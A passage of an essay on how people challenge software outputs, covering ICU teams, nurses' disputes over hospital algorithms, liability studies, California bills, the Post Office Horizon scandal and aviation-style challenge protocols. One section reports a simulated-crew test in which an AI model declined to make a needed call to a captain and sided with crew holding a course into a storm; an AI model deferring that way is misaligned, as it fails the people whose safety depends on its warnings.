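People can also use evidence from a machine when they object to another person. Nadine Bienefeld, who had earlier surveyed aircrew about their silence, and her colleagues observed intensive care staff in a simulation at a Swiss teaching hospital (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023, *Human-AI teaming*). They put 180 doctors and nurses into 45 teams of four and gave each team a life-threatening case to diagnose and treat. Each team had a ventilator that adjusted itself continuously to the patient's breathing, a type that everyone had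 worked with for at least six months.

An observer used video to code the teams' behavior. The codes included searching the ventilator's data, asking a colleague for information, and voicing doubt or contradicting what somebody was saying or doing. In the paper's example of voicing doubt or contradicting, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis, citing the ventilator's breathing curves as one reason.

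The researchers then counted how often one behaviour came immediately after another, and used a z value to compare the count with what chance would produce. A z value above 1.96 means the sequence was significantly more common than expected, and one below −1.96 means it was significantly less common. They did this separately for the 22 teams that had treated the patient best and for the other 23.

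The table gives the z values and probabilities printed in the paper. The last column gives the probability that each z value would ordinarily imply.

| Sequence | Teams | z | Printed p | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then speaking up | Higher-performing | 5.09 | 0.000 | below 0.001 |
| | Lower-performing | 0.87 | 0.273 | 0.38 |
| Asking a colleague, then speaking up | Higher-performing | −2.06 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
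| | Lower-performing | −1.92 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then a new hypothesis | Higher-performing | 3.01 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| | Lower-performing | 1.55 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Asking a colleague, then a new hypothesis | Higher-performing | −2.68 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| | Lower-performing | −3.03 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Most of the printed probabilities are slightly off. Five of them equal the height of the bell curve at the z value instead of the area in its tails, which suggests that somebody used the wrong function. The only error that matters is the printed 0.012, which looks like 0.12 with the decimal point in the wrong place and makes an unremarkable result look significant. The paper also describes the −1.92 as significant, although it falls short of the paper's own cut-off.

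The main result still holds after these corrections. In higher-performing teams, people often spoke up straight after consulting the ventilator, while in lower-performing teams they did so about as often as expected by chance. The difference between 5.09 and 0.87 is also too large to dismiss as noise. For new hypotheses, the difference between 3.01 and 1.55 could be noise, so there is little evidence that higher-performing teams differed in that respect.

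Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable raising a doubt when a machine has given them grounds for it. The London surgical staff described a similar benefit from having a guideline to cite, and a reading on a screen may help for the same reasons.

The pattern also has more mundane explanations. When a nurse asks a doctor a question, the doctor usually answers next, which leaves less room for an objection. When a nurse reads a screen, no reply follows, and the nurse's next remark may well be about what the screen showed. Conversational turn-taking could therefore explain the contrast between ventilator and colleague, even if people felt equally safe in both cases. The ventilator's effect on team performance is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign teams to consult it more or less. Good teams may simply be better at noticing when a reading contradicts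 a colleague.

The higher-performing teams did not speak up significantly more often overall than the other teams, and they consulted the ventilator no more often. Any advantage they had in communication was in connecting speaking up with consulting the ventilator.

Above all, the people who spoke up were contradicting colleagues. The study did not count objections to the ventilator's own settings, nor did it plant errors for the ventilator to make. A machine that helps a junior challenge a wrong diagnosis could just as easily support a senior's wrong diagnosis if its reading is misleading. Bienefeld and colleagues also worry that staff who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing doubts that no machine supports.

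### Letting an AI object on a junior's behalf

If juniors stay quiet because they fear seniors, software that passes on their objections anonymously might help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean volunteers in 24 online chat groups. They randomly labelled three members of each group as seniors and one as a junior. The group had to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a cautious choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide the junior's bonus.

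Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. For the decision with AI, an agent joined the chat and, after every eight messages, questioned whatever the majority seemed to favour. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The researchers told only the juniors about this channel, so that the seniors could not work out which of the agent's messages came from a person.

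Juniors felt less safe when they could speak privately through the agent, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Their psychological safety averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale without AI and 3.17 with the private channel, and their feeling of being marginalised rose from 3.46 to 4.42. When the agent made only its own arguments, psychological safety barely changed, at 4.08, and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion than they had been without AI.

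Interviews suggest that one reason is that seniors ignored the agent. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the agent posted a junior's opinion, the junior watched three superiors disregard it. One junior had expected the opinion to get more recognition coming from an AI, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. When the agent made its own arguments, the seniors could ignore it without rejecting anything the junior had said, and its disagreement made the junior less conspicuous.

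Anonymity also made it hard to escalate a concern. A junior who wanted to press the point had to wait eight messages for the agent's next turn, or argue for it openly and risk being identified as its source. The agent could not tell the seniors that a member of the group was worried, though that might have persuaded them more than anything else in the message. Juniors described the extra work of deciding what to tell the agent and what to say themselves while still trying to follow the discussion.

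Only 12 juniors used the private channel, too few to measure the size of the drop precisely. But their ratings of their own influence and of support from teammates also fell, so the result does not depend on one question. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and some participants found its questions arbitrary or its wording too formal. A model that wrote better might have held the seniors' attention longer.

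It is also unclear how much the AI label contributed. Some seniors said they gave the messages less weight because no person had written them, and several participants thought they would have paid more attention to a human. But the seniors were told to favour the cautious option, and groups chose the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time across the experiment, so the seniors might have dismissed the same messages from a junior. Lee and colleagues did not test this by posting identical messages under a human name.

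The seniors also did not know that the agent could be speaking for a colleague. If an organisation told its senior staff this, they might take the agent's objections more seriously, because ignoring the agent could mean ignoring a person. But juniors would lose some anonymity, since in a group with only one junior the seniors could easily guess whose objection it was.

### An arrangement nobody has tested

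People do seem to find it socially easier to contradict a machine than a person. The Manitoba volunteers argued with a robot when they could have politely obeyed it, and Wang's participants said they would rather criticise an algorithm's plan than a manager's. This is useful where the machine itself can change course in response to an objection. But in most organisations a person decides whether to accept a machine's output, and Lee's juniors found that people with more power could still ignore them when they spoke through software.

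In his dispute over the sepsis alert, Adam Hart doubted the software's output but had to contradict a charge nurse who was relying on it. None of these experiments reproduces that situation. The volunteers in Manitoba objected to the robot directly, Bienefeld's staff used a machine's readings against a colleague's view, and Lee's juniors opposed a choice that the seniors themselves preferred.

The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A junior might find it easier to tell a senior "the software is wrong" than "you are wrong", because it spares the senior's pride. But a senior who believes the software is objective may think the junior has even less standing to question it. A senior who has already acted on the output will also have a decision to defend, and blaming the software may not make that decision easier to defend.

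Researchers could compare the two kinds of authority by adapting one of the surgical or anaesthetic simulations. A senior would instruct each junior to give a wrong dose, telling half of them that the dose was the senior's own decision and the other half that the hospital's software had calculated it. Observers would record what each junior said and how the senior responded. Another group would need to check the same doses alone, with nobody to offend. Without this group, researchers could not tell whether juniors who said nothing about the software's dose were afraid to question it or had not noticed that it was wrong.

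## Reports from workplaces that use algorithms

In most experiments on machine advice, participants could reject the advice without fear of punishment. A nurse who rejects it at work may break a hospital rule, lose points on a performance score or end up in court, and someone whose accounts don't balance may have to prove that the computer is wrong. It is people who decide what happens to anyone who disagrees with the software.

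The recent accounts are mostly from American nurses, many of them through unions that were bargaining with the nurses' employers and lobbying for laws on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, National Nurses United is more adversarial about AI than most American unions, though it accepts that AI might help its members. Union representatives know a lot about disputes because they attend the meetings, but they hear less from nurses who are content with the software.

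### Rules that come with an alert

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began using a chest sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and alerted nurses to changes. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a representative of the California Nurses Association, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful.

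Beebe had asked for a formal discussion with managers before the sensor arrived. The nurses wanted to know how it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond. She says managers had few clear answers, and she felt they saw the questions as resistance to technology. Nurses heard that the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measured, and that changes in heart rate and breathing come late.

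UC Davis stopped using the sensor after about a year. Beebe says nurses detected trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. UC Davis says it tried the sensor alongside its existing monitors and found no clear advantage. Managers may have dismissed the nurses' questions at first, but they ran a trial that could prove the nurses right and acted on the result.

Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, where staff must evaluate every monitoring alert. He says the rule takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. But the rule only requires an evaluation, whereas the protocol in Adam Hart's case went straight from an alert to intravenous fluids. A nurse in Modesto who doubts an alert loses some time but can still decide what the patient needs, and may discover that the alert was right.

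If Mitchell is right that about half of the alerts are false, the other half are real, which would be a good rate for warnings of an uncommon emergency. Kaiser says that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions. According to 404 Media, Kaiser has estimated that one of its systems, Advance Alert, which analyses patients' data every hour, saves 500 lives a year. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) found that patients who reached the alert threshold were less likely to die if their hospital had already introduced the system. Kaiser's own researchers led the study and did not assign hospitals at random. Nurses working remotely also reviewed the alerts before contacting the ward, so part of the benefit may have come from their review.

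Some software gives staff no way to record a disagreement. In a 2024 union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40 percent of nurses at facilities where software predicts patients' outcomes and complications said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. A nurse can still disregard a score she can't edit, but if she has nowhere to record her doubt, the next person to open the patient's record will see only the score.

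### Scores for the nurses themselves

Kaiser's advice nurses take patients' phone calls and judge how urgently they need care. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised them or called them into performance meetings for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that call time counted towards a monthly score. Kaiser replied that it "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" and that people oversee its quality tools. Managers could question individual long calls without using an average, but that would not explain the monthly score the nurses described.

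Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, said she had seen colleagues receive lower scores for overriding the software's recommendations based on their professional opinion. This is the most direct report of a penalty for an override, but it is one person's account and doesn't establish who was right on those calls. A nurse who overrides a sound recommendation to send someone to hospital has made a mistake that a manager should be able to point out. But if nurses lose points even when they are right, the scoring discourages them from using the knowledge Kaiser hired them for. Monitoring would then push nurses to follow the software, whereas Almog's participants followed it less when they expected a review.

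A nurse may also change what she does without a manager intervening. One described a call from an elderly woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, although she expected the call to skew her average for weeks.

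One long call may have raised Sanchez's average less than she feared. For a nurse who takes 100 calls a week averaging 12 minutes, replacing one of them with a 72-minute call would raise the week's average by only 36 seconds. But she had reason to worry, because she had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found no fault except the length of a single call, although she had not seen anyone fired for a long call.

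In the summer of 2024, Kaiser also began testing an AI tool that rated empathy and tone of voice on calls, according to the nurses. One said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition asking for more transparency and the right to use their professional judgement, and the tests ended that November. The union regards this as successful resistance, but Kaiser declined to discuss the tool and may have planned to stop then anyway. Nurses who sign a petition also stand out less than a nurse who complains alone.

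It is unclear whether any of this harmed patients. The nurses don't learn what happens after a call ends. CalMatters, which now includes The Markup, asked the state regulator for records in 2024 and found no complaints against Kaiser about call times. But a patient who got rushed advice probably wouldn't know that a score was the reason.

Monitoring of nurses seems to be common elsewhere too. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65 percent of nursing professionals said their behaviour was being tracked.

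### A schedule that nobody nearby can change

The American hospital chain HCA Healthcare uses software called Timpani to schedule shifts at more than 130 hospitals. Nurses said it had made them work six shifts in a row, according to a Bloomberg report carried by El Financiero as *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Nurses don't need special knowledge to notice a schedule like that, but they have to find someone who can change it.

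In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) describe a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling software. She finds nobody and works the shift she had asked not to work. Susan is a fictional composite of nurses' real experiences, so her story can't show how common this problem is. The institute campaigns against the power of AI companies and treats the spread of AI in nursing as part of that problem. Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors.

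National Nurses United says that Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville. If so, a nurse's own manager may agree that a schedule is unreasonable but be unable to fix it. This differs from a cockpit, where a captain who accepts the first officer's concern can act on it.

Other reports describe similar complaints. 1199SEIU's *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026) states that Timpani was denying workers time off in Florida and ignoring their preferences. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports ignored preferences and concerns about staffing at several locations. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) announced that HCA nurses would protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir,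 a software firm. The union says Timpani uses Palantir's technology.

An article in the company's own magazine gives a very different account. It quotes Kalli Lynch, a nurse coordinator in a newborn intensive care unit, who says that Timpani makes it easier to enter preferences and requests for time off, and to change a schedule (HCA Healthcare). She and the dissatisfied nurses could both be right, because a request can be easy to enter and still be refused. Lynch also creates schedules for a small team, whereas most nurses only receive them.

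HCA also told Becker's Hospital Review in 2024 that it works closely with doctors and nurses to identify and develop technology. According to the publication's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*, nurses in six states had just won three-year HCA contracts that included safeguards on AI. The later complaints suggest that these contracts did not settle the matter, although they covered only some of HCA's hospitals.

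Even a good schedule will disappoint some people, because somebody has to work nights and holidays. A refused request is therefore weak evidence that the software made a mistake. Six shifts in a row would be more worrying, but an understaffed hospital might have assigned them even without software.

Some workers have even less access to a manager than HCA's nurses. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) examines food-delivery workers whose apps assign and evaluate their work. It describes "enforced silence", in which the system's design leaves workers few ways to raise a concern or contest a decision. Most theories of silence assume that there is a manager to tell and that people keep quiet from fear, resignation or a wish to protect others. A courier with no manager may have none of these motives and still go unheard. Restaurants and customers can make this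 better or worse, and some workers find informal ways to cope.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

A doctor who overrides an algorithm's correct recommendation may later have to explain the decision in court. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how ordinary people would judge such a case. More than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had spotted the problem.

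When the AI had flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had not, about 73 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 56 percent when there was no AI and 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed. The difference between 56 and 50 percent could easily be chance, but a correct AI finding clearly made participants judge the radiologist more harshly. The results for lung cancer were similar. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

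In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

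Both studies suggest that departing from AI advice can be legally risky. But neither could show the benefit of a good override, because every patient in the scenarios was harmed. A doctor who correctly rejects a recommendation usually faces no lawsuit, because no patient is injured. Fear of liability can therefore push doctors towards following AI even when their overrides help more patients than they hurt.

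Doctors' opinions of each other may, by contrast, discourage doctors from relying on algorithms. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, found that clinicians thought less of a doctor's skill if the doctor relied mainly on generative AI. The effect was smaller if the doctor used the AI to verify a decision. A doctor who worries about looking negligent for ignoring the software might therefore also worry about looking incompetent for following it.

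Participants in the liability experiments read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses explain what a competent doctor would have done and then deliberate together. The experiments are therefore better evidence of first impressions than of trial outcomes. They also did not test how jurors would judge a nurse who had overridden a score.

### California's two bills

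Californian lawmakers considered these risks in 2026. The July version of one bill, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can use independent professional judgement when software informs the care they give, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that its definition of AI was too broad, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill.

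The other bill, AB 2575, dealt more directly with the consequences of an override. According to a California Legislature analysis of an April version, staff providing direct care could override the software's output when they judged it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not retaliate against them solely for overriding an output or for relying on one. A company that developed or deployed the software could not defend itself in court by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. National Nurses United argued that this would stop companies from scapegoating workers.

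The bill addressed a real problem, because a worker can be blamed whether she overrides the software or follows it. If she overrides it and the patient dies, her employer may say she ignored a warning. If she follows a wrong output, the employer may say the software was only advisory and the decision was hers.

Hospitals opposed the bill. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of opponents, argued that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make care decisions. The association's *Bill Tracker* also objected that the bill would have barred hospitals from taking action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". Hospitals do need to be able to discipline someone who carelessly dismisses a correct sepsis alert. The word "solely" in the April version might have let them punish the carelessness rather than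 the override itself, but the two would often be hard to separate.

On 30 September, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. Californian law now protects professional judgement but lacks those protections, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Newsom did sign other limits on how employers can use AI to terminate, override or monitor workers, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

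### The Post Office and the missing money

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. If Horizon showed that a branch should have more money than it held, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

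Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions and saw it double. She and other sub-postmasters were told that nobody else was having such problems. This was false, and it kept them from learning that others shared their doubts, which would have been one of the best reasons to trust those doubts. Some concluded that they must have made mistakes themselves. Hamilton eventually pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

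Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In 2007 a judge ruled that Horizon had been working properly. The Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

Castleton noticed the discrepancy, thought the computer was the cause and told the organisation that could investigate it. But he could not inspect the software's error records, so he could show only that the figures made no sense to him.

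Alan Bates, another former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants in a group action. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that the original version was not "remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Hamilton and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The Post Office and Fujitsu have apologised.

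Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted based on Horizon evidence, and reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

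Horizon handled most transactions correctly, and the Post Office pointed to its general reliability. But a system can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that lead to an accusation. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 24, a third of the sub-postmasters under suspicion are innocent.

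### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to contest the figures. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement after the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, argued that it was impractical as systems became more complex. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

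This presumption saves a lot of time when nobody has a serious reason to doubt a record. If a defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable. But the best evidence is often in error logs that belong to the prosecutor or its supplier, and a defendant may not know what to ask for. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office investigated the sub-postmasters, prosecuted them and was responsible for disclosing evidence that could help the defence. The Court of Appeal found serious failures of disclosure.

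Parliament's 2024 legislation overturned Horizon convictions but left in place the legal presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption for criminal cases. Ministers wanted a rule that would prevent another scandal like Horizon without requiring prosecutors to prove that every text message or breathalyser was reliable. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the presumption remained in force while the ministry considered the responses.

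### When people speak up and nothing changes

Beebe, Castleton and the nurses who signed Kaiser's petition spoke up as people are trained to do, and Castleton did much more than the two-challenge rule requires. Their main difficulty was at the next step, getting others to listen. The responses they received included several of the kinds that Pandolfo and colleagues found in aviation. The Post Office's helpline engaged with some calls by giving instructions, but it dismissed the underlying concern by claiming that nobody else had a problem.

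Journalists and courts mostly hear about people who complained, so silence may be more common in organisations that use algorithms than these reports suggest. Many sub-postmasters paid shortfalls from their own money without a public dispute, and the nurse who cut short a call never raised her concern with a manager.

A steep authority gradient between two people often depends on how one of them behaves. In Barzallo Salazar's trial, a few sentences from the surgeon changed what students did. A kind charge nurse can do less about a protocol she has no power to change, or about a score calculated elsewhere. But an organisation can change a rule for everyone at once, which is much easier than improving how every senior doctor behaves.

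Managers also enforce the rules for different reasons. Some trust the software and need evidence that it can be wrong. Others privately share a nurse's doubt but fear head office, so they need permission to act on that doubt. Both may look equally unyielding to the nurse, although their own superiors are the obstacle for the second group.

These cases show how contradicting a machine can have bad consequences, but not how often it does. News outlets rarely report on alerts that help nurses save patients, or on overrides that managers accept. The Markup reports that two thirds of the nurses in the 2024 union survey said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer-generated prediction. The survey did not establish whether the nurses or the predictions were right, and a single disagreement in a career was enough for a nurse to be counted.

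Most of these accounts also don't establish how accurate the system was. Horizon is an exception because the High Court examined its error records in detail, after years of litigation. To measure the accuracy of the hospital tools, someone would have to compare their outputs with what happened to patients, including those whose nurses overrode the tools. Outsiders would first need to know which tools a hospital uses, and Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list.

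## Applying challenge protocols to machine outputs

A hospital that writes a protocol for acting on a sepsis alert could also write one for disputing it. Researchers in aviation and medicine have suggested borrowing the methods that crews use to challenge each other, but most of these suggestions are untested. Good software is usually right, so a procedure that makes challenges easier can make some decisions worse.

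### Software as a member of the crew

In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018) at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed extending CRM to automation. Their main tool is the *working agreement*, a plan that sets out in advance who does what and when responsibility changes hands. For example, an autopilot might follow a route on its own but alert the pilot and wait for approval if it detects a hazard. The agreement can also specify when the system should "speak up" about a problem with the pilot's plan, with a threshold so that it doesn't suggest a new route every time the wind shifts.

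They also want information to flow both ways. A pilot choosing where to land with a sick passenger may know things about the local hospitals that aren't in the software's data, and should be able to enter them. The pilot could also enter a plan and see the software's estimates of fuel, arrival time and risk. When the software recommends an airport, it would show its reasoning and the options it had compared. This would help most when the recommendation is wrong, because a pilot can't easily check it without knowing what went into it.

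Shively and colleagues report no trial of these ideas. They mostly treat the software as a junior colleague whose warnings a person might ignore. They assume that automation "will not fear speaking up", so they see the difficulty as getting people to listen. A nurse who receives a wrong sepsis alert has the opposite problem, because the risk is that the nurse will follow it.

That assumption is less safe for language models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) placed AI models in crews facing scenarios based on real accidents. In one, the model is the flight engineer on an airliner running out of fuel, as happened on United 173. In another, a ship is heading into a storm. The third mate's rough plot suggests danger, but the captain answered an earlier warning by telling the mate to stop panicking. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave reasons to call the captain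 but never offered to make the call. It then sided with crew members who wanted to hold their course because the plot was unverified. The crew decided to wait until 0500, when the ship would be in hurricane-force winds.

The transcript shows that a model can give way to a group even though it has no career to protect, but one transcript can't show how often models do this.

Adding software to a team may also change how much people talk. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. When the task became harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the mixed teams talked less. A protocol that relies on conversation may therefore be hardest for mixed teams to use when the work is most difficult.

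### Cross-checking in the cockpit

Pilots already have rules for checking automation. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states that a safe and correct flight path is the highest priority of every pilot on the crew. Their duties include checking the path and intervening if it is wrong. The first officer therefore has a duty to question an autopilot that is turning the wrong way, whoever programmed it.

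One common routine is *verbalise, verify, monitor*. Before changing an autopilot setting, a pilot says what they intend to do. The other pilot checks that it matches the plan, and both then watch what the aircraft does. The routine can catch an error before anyone is worried.

A nurse could use the same routine before giving a dose that software has calculated, by asking a colleague to check the dose against the patient's weight and kidney function. This check would add little if the colleague only confirmed that the dose in the syringe matched the one on the screen. The co-pilots in Skitka's study had a similar weakness as a check, because they relied on the same aid as the pilots.

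A working group advising the FAA considered calling out changes in the autopilot's mode less important than understanding what the mode would make the aircraft do. Similarly, when a doctor reads out a risk score on a ward round, everyone hears it, but nobody has yet checked it.

Pilots also have a rule for when they no longer understand the automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff, describes how they reduce the level of automation step by step, or switch it off, until they know what is happening again. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana 214 relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed, without realising that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco. A paper for the FAA lists the crash among accidents in which crews failed to monitor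 the flight path, and attributes these failures partly to airlines' poor procedures and training.

Switching off the software only works if people can do the job without it. A nurse can examine a patient without a sepsis alert, but a sub-postmaster could not submit accounts without Horizon.

### Rehearsing the software's mistakes

Ong and colleagues propose simulations in which medical AI fails, so that clinicians can practise deciding when to trust it, question it or override it. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI and a minimum amount of work without it. They cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it.

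Unannounced breaks from the AI could reveal this loss of skill, but they don't test whether doctors notice the AI's mistakes. A doctor might be good at finding adenomas alone and still accept a mistaken all-clear from the software.

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, also want to expose clinicians to AI errors in simulations and discuss their responses afterwards. They argue that the simulated AI should have the delays, uncertainty and failures of real clinical systems, because practice with an idealised assistant would teach the wrong habits. They acknowledge that existing scales for scoring teamwork do not measure the quality of override decisions, and that researchers do not yet know whether such training improves work with real patients.

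Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, extend the two-challenge rule to algorithms. They want questioning an output to be as routine and safe as questioning a senior colleague's plan. They suggest adding a faulty AI output to a team simulation that a hospital already runs, which would be cheaper than designing a new course.

| Method | Evidence when the source is software |
|---|---|
| Working agreements and two-way communication | Proposed in 2018, with no trial reported |
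| Cross-checking automation and switching it off when confused | Established airline practice, but only proposed for medical AI |
| Simulations with AI errors, and unannounced breaks from AI | Proposed in 2026 |
| The two-challenge rule for algorithms | Proposed in 2026 |
| Training about errors of omission and commission | Tested by Skitka, whose students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events |
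| AI models as crew members who should raise concerns | Early tests in simulated crews |

### Who has to answer

Yuh and colleagues describe a nurse working with software that scores each patient's risk of readmission. The nurse sees that patients in one demographic group keep getting lower scores than others. As a result, those patients get less follow-up care. They ask what two challenges would look like when the "colleague" is an algorithm and nobody in the room built it, but leave the question for teachers to discuss. One possible answer adapts the four steps of PACE.

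| Step | What the nurse does | Who must answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks what information produced this patient's score | The software's display, or someone who can look it up | The team treats the score as unchecked |
| Alert | Says that the score looks too low, and why | The doctor who is about to act on it | The nurse goes to the next step |
| Challenge | Asks for follow-up care despite the score | A named clinician with the power to override it | The nurse goes to the next step after an agreed time |
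| Emergency | Sets the score aside for this patient | Nobody, because the protocol already allows it | The patient gets the follow-up that staff would have arranged without the score |

The doctor has to answer with a reason that concerns the patient. "She scored as low risk" only repeats the output that the nurse is disputing. If the doctor gives no other reason, repeating the concern to them is unlikely to help, so the third step brings in someone else. Yuh and colleagues point out that junior staff sometimes understand AI better than their seniors do. The best person to hear the concern may therefore be a pharmacist or a specialist in clinical software, if the hospital has given that person the power to act.

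When software does not respond to a challenge, organisations rarely treat that as a failure to answer. Under the original two-challenge rule, a first officer can take control if the captain does not answer two challenges. Lee Castleton kept calling the Horizon helpline, but the Post Office continued to hold him to the figures he disputed.

Letting a challenge take effect when nobody responds is easy to justify for follow-up care, because an unnecessary appointment does little harm. It is harder to justify when both acting and waiting are dangerous. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding and a small blood clot in the lung. Hypothetical software recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment.

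The proposed "rule of disagreement" would require a second physician's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Pozzi and colleagues object to extending it to the treatment decision in their example because finding a second physician takes time, and that physician might recommend yet another treatment. They also reject always following the software or always overruling it. In their example, the doctor could reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the software had recommended at first. A protocol with only "accept" and "override" buttons would exclude that option.

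These objections don't rule out a second opinion with a time limit. The hospital would have to decide beforehand what treatment the patient gets while waiting for it, which is a medical decision that a general rule about AI can't settle.

A successful challenge would correct the readmission score for only one patient. The nurse's larger concern, that the score is wrong for a whole group of patients, also needs to reach someone who can change or withdraw the software. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends using reviews after the event to update both the AI models and the staff's protocols, including the thresholds for escalation.

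### What more challenges would do

Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. Staff doubt 40 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the right ones, so they have 20 justified doubts and 95 mistaken ones. They voice half of each. The person who decides whether to override the software accepts 80 percent of the justified challenges and 10 percent of the mistaken ones. These overrides fix 8 errors and spoil about 5 correct outputs.

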